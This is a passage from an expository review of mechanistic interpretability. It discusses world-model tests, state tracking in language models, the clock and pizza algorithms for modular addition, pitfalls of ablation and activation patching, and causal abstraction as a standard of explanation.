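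A model can also predict legal moves without a coherent state, because many states allow the same next move. In a city with a regular street grid, "go straight on" is legal at most junctions, so a model that often confuses two junctions can still give legal directions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests:

- If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
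- If two sequences lead to different states, the model should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York. The models almost always predicted legal turns, but they failed the tests badly and often failed to produce valid routes after forced detours. So good predictions on familiar sequences do not establish that a model has a coherent map. However, these models, like the Othello model, were trained only on their own task, so the results do not show what a model learns about streets or games from ordinary text.

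### Objects and variables in text

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, tested whether models can keep track of changes described in ordinary English. Each prompt described the contents of several boxes and a series of changes, such as moving an object from one box to another, and the model had to give the final contents. Of the models tested without fine-tuning, which included GPT-3 and Flan-T5, only GPT-3.5 models could do this. The GPT-3.5 models had been trained on large amounts of code, which suggests that code helps, but the models also differed in other ways.

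A more recent benchmark, StateBench, separates four levels of difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) defines them by how an update can change a variable:

| Level | Kind of update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set a value once | let x = 4 |
| 2 | Replace a value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| 3 | Change a value using itself | x = x + 5 |
| 4 | Exchange values between variables | x, y = y, x |

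Level 2 corresponds to the resettable memory, level 3 adds modular counters, and level 4 includes non-solvable tasks such as tracking permutations of five objects. The researchers derived the easier versions of each problem from the level 4 version, so all four versions have the same number of variables and have updates in the same positions.

The researchers tested Olmo 3 7B and its hybrid counterpart, which adds recurrent layers, without training them on the task. The models had to choose among five final states, and the researchers reported each model's best result over six ways of writing the problem. Both models did well on level 1 and reached about 90 per cent on level 2, with lower accuracy on longer problems. On level 4, they did no better than chance at any length.

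This is probably because ordinary training did not teach the 7-billion-parameter models a method they could apply to these problems, even though a suitable one exists. Too few layers cannot explain it, since the shortest problems had only eight updates, and combining eight updates in pairs takes three layers. The hybrid's architecture cannot explain it either, since much smaller hybrids trained directly on StateBench learned level 4 at the lengths they had practised.

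The researchers also tested four commercial models from 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), which had to write the final state themselves. All four did well on levels 1 and 2, but their accuracy on levels 3 and 4 fell to chance as the inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A general inability to read long inputs probably does not explain this drop, since the models succeeded on the easier levels. The scores do not show which algorithm the models used on the shorter problems they solved.

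Among the directly trained models, versions of Gated DeltaNet that cannot change the sign of a stored value solved level 3, even on sequences far longer than those in training. An earlier theorem seemed to show that such layers could not even compute parity, but it assumed exact arithmetic. The new work constructs a layer that uses rounding to alternate between two states, so layers without sign changes can implement some kinds of counter.

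### Tracking variables in real code

The harder levels matter only if ordinary text requires them. The benchmark's paper therefore counts the steps in a program at which changing a variable could affect the final output. If a program sets x to 4 and later to 2, changing x before the second assignment has no effect, but if it repeatedly adds 5 to x, a change at any step alters the result. For samples from CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand short Python functions, the counts peaked at both very low and very high values. Some realistic code therefore seems to require the harder tracking, while much of it does not.

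Code also gives a model fewer chances to learn the state than the permutation experiments did. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote permutations of five objects as Python sessions that rearrange variables and occasionally print some of their values. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions with 64 commands. The model's accuracy fell quickly as the printed values became less frequent when each command swapped two variables, and it did not learn the task when each command could rearrange all five.

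A linear RNN that could change the sign of stored values did learn the harder version and remained accurate on longer sessions. One of its heads consistently used the sign-changing setting. Preventing sign changes in that head sharply reduced accuracy, while preventing them in any other head had no effect. Next-token prediction can therefore produce the mechanism from the theory, although this training text was also made for the purpose.

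Real programs are also difficult because a reader may not know which update took place. Suppose a program swaps a and b with probability 1/2. The model should then give each order a probability of 1/2. If the program next prints a and the output is a's original value, the probabilities should become 1 and 0. One way to compute this is to set the excluded order's probability to zero, which leaves 1/2 and 0, and then divide by the total. A linear RNN cannot do that division as part of its update, so over 20 such rounds the remaining number would shrink to about one millionth, and rounding errors could overwhelm it. A nonlinear RNN can rescale its state at every step.

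## Could a different explanation fit the same evidence?

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied some of the same language models as Nikankin and colleagues but described a different method of adding two numbers. Such disputes should be easier to settle in a very small network, where researchers can run every possible input and inspect every weight. The standard test case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers have described two algorithms that small networks might use for this task, but they still disagree about whether the two are really different.

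### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but became accurate on the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

The trained network places each number a on a circle, at the point

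E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

Here p is the modulus, and the frequency k determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, which requires products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every candidate answer c by

clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

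which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network used five frequencies and added up their scores. The five waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

Five cosines of this form, with fitted weights, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, but removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

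### Averaging positions

An attention head can multiply because its attention weights and its values both depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this ability by giving every position the same fixed weight. The network still learned to add numbers modulo 59, and they concluded that it used a different algorithm, which they called the pizza, from the angle-adding one they called the clock.

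The pizza algorithm starts from the same circles but averages the two points:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the average gives half the sum, which is ambiguous. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 6 and 7 points towards 6.5, and the average of 10 and 3 points the opposite way, towards 0.5. Both pairs add up to 13, which is 1 on the clock. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because 6.5 becomes 13 and 0.5 becomes 1, which are the same place on the clock.

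To double the angle, the network needs a function that treats opposite points alike, such as the absolute value. An MLP can build one from two neurons, one active for positive numbers and the other for negative numbers. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The result is

pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the network's confidence depend on the difference between the inputs. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the correct answer gets these scores:

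| Sum | Answer | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the correct answer for that pair is 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. A network can compensate with other circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The fixed-attention network was 32.8 per cent accurate with only one circle left in its embeddings and 91.4 per cent accurate with three. A network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with three.

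### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues devised two tests. One uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in each number's embedding would change a logit. If a network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, the same change to either must have the same effect on the logit. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over 100 combinations of inputs and candidate answers. It was 99.4 per cent for the fixed-attention network and 33.4 per cent for the ordinary one.

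The clock formula implies a lower figure, because for a single circle the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. The ordinary network is therefore clearly not a pure pizza, but it does not behave exactly like a clock either.

The other test, called distance irrelevance, measures whether the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. The score is the logit's average spread among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is 0 if the difference completely determines the logit. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

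A good fit to the logits is not decisive, because a rival formula can fit them well too. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, but the clock formula still explained 75 per cent. The two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of 1/2. A suitably scaled clock formula would therefore explain (2/π)² / (1/2), or 81 per cent, of the variance in a perfect pizza network.

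Nanda and colleagues found 95 per cent, which is above that limit and favours the clock for their network. Their frequency ablations do not help to decide between the clock and the pizza, because a pizza network would also depend on a few frequencies and could do without the others.

A well-established account of a model's algorithm can still leave a step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs for every input to confirm that it doubles the angle. This shows what the MLP computes, but not how its neurons do it. The 2024 paper analyses the MLP's computation as a form of numerical integration.

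Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher share. But these results include only networks that represent numbers on clear circles. About a third of the one-layer networks did so, but only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The researchers describe some of the other representations but leave their algorithms for future work.

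### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

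A prime modulus such as 59 doesn't split up in this way. But a neuron that follows a cosine is active for a broad group of answers that are close together on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and only the correct answer gets strong support from all of them. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They proved that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

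m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus, ρ is the required probability of success and δm is the required lead of the correct answer over every other. With n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this gives five frequencies. Earlier researchers had typically found three to seven in trained networks.

On this account, clock and pizza are two ways of implementing the same abstract procedure, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures, so they are the same algorithm at one level of description but differ at a lower one.

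Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that networks with ordinary attention do not use the clock at all. According to their model, each neuron in the first MLP layer receives the input

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal for every neuron with a given frequency, those neurons receive only the sum E_a + E_b, as in the pizza. The researchers downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one classed as a clock and the other as a pizza. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency. The neurons in both networks were also most active when a and b were close together, which was supposed to distinguish a pizza from a clock.

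This is good evidence that the two networks resemble each other at an early stage, but the conclusion that the clock never occurs depends heavily on the formula used to model the neurons. A term for a plus a term for b can never equal cos(w(a + b)), so no neuron that fits the formula can be part of a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks have an extra term that depends on a + b, so attention does some of the multiplication.

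Their data also still show a difference on the original gradient test. They measured the distance between the designs' score distributions, which reached 1.35 for the least similar designs and was 0.78 between the fixed-attention and ordinary-attention networks. On the other test, distance irrelevance, the distance between those two was only 0.21. Neither test separates every pair of networks, but the two designs differ systematically in how they respond to changes in their inputs. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on whether an algorithm's description includes the step at which multiplication takes place.

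The same trigonometry appears in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained to do modular addition with images. Using the readout analysis of Nanda and colleagues, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features in the model that combine according to the angle-addition identities. So similar representations can form outside transformers, although the readout is better evidence for the result of the calculation than for the steps that led to it.

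### When other heads compensate

Language models are too large for researchers to test every input, so they rely more on interventions such as ablation. Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small illustrates the difficulties. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model has to predict "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit works roughly as follows:

1. Several heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred before.
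2. Other heads carry this information to the last position and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven groups. When they removed the three main name movers, the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name. They called these heads backup name movers.

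A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing, because later components may compensate for its removal. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and removing it causes a later head that had added nothing to add 2.5. The measured effect of the ablation is then only 0.5. This correctly measures how much worse the model gets without the head, but greatly understates what the head contributes in the intact model.

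Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance by giving later layers abnormal inputs, even when the component's activation is replaced with an average, as Yin and Steinhardt did. For example, the modular addition networks represent numbers as points on a circle, and the average of those points is the centre, which doesn't represent any number. Replacing an activation with one from another real input avoids this problem, though the new activation may still conflict with the rest of the prompt.

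If an attention head serves two purposes, ablating it disrupts both, so researchers can attribute the effect to the wrong mechanism even when the ablation works as intended. This can happen when induction heads also score highly as function-vector heads.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced everything outside it with averages from similar prompts and measured the logit difference between the two names. The difference was 3.10 for the circuit, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56.

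This figure depends on the replacement values. The averages came from prompts with the same structure but three different names, so they kept information that all such prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit only had to determine which name came next. With zeros instead, it might also have had to determine that a name was needed.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) systematically compared ablation choices, including whether to remove whole components or only particular connections between them. They found that apparently minor changes could greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness score. They concluded that the score reflects the experimenter's method as well as the circuit, because the choice of ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

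Summary scores can also misrepresent how closely a circuit matches the full model. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 3.5 because some heads contribute 5 and others subtract 1.5. A circuit that omits the opposing heads would score 5/3.5, or 143 per cent, although it reproduces the model less accurately than one that includes them. Averages can hide errors too. If the model scores 3.5 on each of two prompts and a circuit scores 6 and 1, their averages match even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts.

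Faithfulness scores can still show which of two circuits for the same task better reproduces the chosen behaviour, if both are tested in the same way. But Wang and colleagues' 87 per cent and the 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic in Llama come from different tasks, measures and replacements, so comparing them would give little indication of which explanation is more complete.

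### Patching along one direction

Patching a single direction in activation space seems more precise than replacing a whole activation, but it can create an effect that the model does not normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

Suppose an activation has two components, x and y. x is 1 when the correct name is Mary and −1 when it is John, but no later layer reads x. Later layers do read y, and a higher y raises the score of "Mary", but y is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The activation on these prompts is therefore (1, 0) for Mary and (−1, 0) for John.

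An experimenter now copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the Mary run into the John run. The two activations differ by √2 along this direction, so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch has turned a difference in x into a change in y, which raises the score of "Mary". It has activated a dormant path, so the model only appears to use the diagonal direction to choose the name. Copying the whole activation would reveal the problem, because it would give (1, 0), leaving y at 0 and the output unchanged.

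In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its patches. Wu and colleagues don't dispute that the examples are useful. The two groups disagree about how often trained models behave like the example with x and y, and whether a direction is suspect merely because part of it has no effect on later layers.

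Comparing a partial patch with a full one is a useful check in either case. In Zhang and Li's recurrent networks, copying the whole state worked slightly better than copying only the chosen directions, which would be unlikely if those directions had activated a dormant path.

### What attention patterns leave open

Attention patterns can be collected without intervening on the model, which makes them easy to obtain but also easy to overinterpret. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied sequences of nested brackets with a limited depth. For example, after "( [ ]", the next closing bracket must be round.

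It would be natural to look for a head that attends to the last unclosed bracket. But a head can also attend evenly to everything if matching brackets cancel out. Suppose that an earlier layer has marked each bracket with its type and depth, and that the head's value vectors are u for "(", v for "[" and −v for "]". The average is then

(u + v − v)/3 = u/3

which points in the same direction as u, the output of a head that attends only to "(". If later layers use only the direction, they will make the same prediction in both cases.

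Wen and colleagues proved that the attention pattern in a single layer can be nearly random without changing what the network does. Their experiments also showed that ordinary training produces very different patterns, even in networks with tightly restricted designs. Attention patterns can still suggest an algorithm, but that interpretation needs supporting evidence from the value vectors and later layers. The paper's title is broader than this result, since the word "myopic" in it refers to methods that examine individual parts of a network in isolation.

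### Matching an algorithm to a network

A more demanding approach tests every important variable in a proposed algorithm. Researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding changes to the states and variables always have the same effect on the output.

The function XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. For the inputs (1, 1), both are true, so the output is 0. If we replace "a and b" with its value for (0, 0), false, the algorithm outputs 1. So if certain neurons in a network represent "a and b", patching their values from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) should change the network's output from 0 to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such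 patches that produce the predicted output.

This tests more than the signatures that Li, Guo and Andreas used to distinguish algorithms for tracking permutations. A different algorithm could share those signatures. This test doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR perfectly.

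They tried both of the usual strategies. Researchers can first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or they can start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that implement it. Both strategies produced several perfect answers:

- More than one circuit reproduced the network's outputs without error.
- A single circuit had more than one valid interpretation.
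- More than one algorithm achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy.
- A single algorithm matched more than one set of neurons perfectly.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The activation is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). If we count every activation above 0.5 as true, the neuron computes "a or b". If we raise the threshold to 1.5, it computes "a and b". Each description matches the neuron on all four inputs under its own threshold.

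Another natural algorithm for XOR computes "a but not b" and "b but not a" and outputs 1 if either is true. It agrees with the algorithm that uses "or" and "and" on all four possible inputs, so testing the network on more data cannot show which algorithm the network uses. More data can help for tasks with more possible inputs.

Méloux and colleagues chose tiny networks so they could check every possibility. Nobody can do this for a language model, so their results don't show how many equally good explanations a typical language-model circuit has. A larger task might rule out some alternatives by placing more demands on the network, but a larger network also has more parts that could match an explanation.

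### A map that fits any algorithm

The result of a causal abstraction test also depends on how flexible the map may be. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which assign each variable to particular directions in activation space, though the definition does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

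Two of these assumptions show roughly how this can happen. If every input produces a different internal state, a flexible map can assign each state the correct value of any variable, even if the network never computed that variable. If the later layers can also produce every possible answer from some internal state, the map can translate a change in the variable into a state that leads to the required answer, so the network can pass the test even though the map is what computes the variable.

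Sutter and colleagues showed this on language models from the Pythia family. With non-linear maps, the algorithm for finding the indirect object reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy in models with random weights, which could not have learned it. The smallest trained models could also be aligned with the algorithm, even though they cannot do the task. In a separate task that involved comparing items, the first layer had earlier been found to match the algorithm better than later layers, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

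Despite the theorem, finding a good linear map is a substantial result if the same procedure fails on a random network, because a linear map has much less freedom. But using only linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly, and it may store some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix among the evidence for this.

The researchers call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. A simple map may miss a real mechanism, and a complex one may appear to show a mechanism that isn't there. Their experiments suggest that the complexity is informative, since simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match as the language models trained. It would therefore be more informative to report the map's complexity along with its accuracy, and to run the same search on an untrained network as a control,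 much as random labels are used in probing.

### What should count as an explanation?

Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers often tacitly assume that a behaviour has one correct mechanistic explanation. The assumption has some appeal, because if one researcher says that a neuron computes "or" and another says that it computes "and", they do not seem to have understood it equally well. Researchers who take this view need criteria strict enough to exclude most of the explanations that pass today's tests. They could prefer the simplest map, for example, but would then need to argue that it describes what the network implements.

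Others accept that several explanations can be valid. Philosophers of science have long pointed out that explanations can coexist if they answer different questions or leave out different details. In McCracken and colleagues' account, for example, a network can implement both the approximate Chinese remainder theorem and a more specific algorithm, such as the pizza algorithm. This doesn't resolve the XOR cases, though, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail and still found incompatible ones.

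A third position is that we should judge an explanation by what people can do with it. If two explanations predict the same outputs and the same effects of every intervention anyone cares about, choosing between them may not matter. Barez and colleagues call a related approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers can meet this standard, but an explanation that works for the interventions tried so far can fail on new inputs. The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answer to almost every sum, yet they predict different levels of confidence for numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Someone who only needs correct sums can ignore this difference, but it matters for predicting which sums will fail first when the network is damaged.

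These positions can be combined. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a framework by Vilas and colleagues (2024) that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests, and Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce and could in principle refute. Zhong and colleagues came close to this standard for modular addition. They wrote down two formulas, derived different predictions from them about gradients and confidence, and published trained networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could later use to challenge their conclusion.
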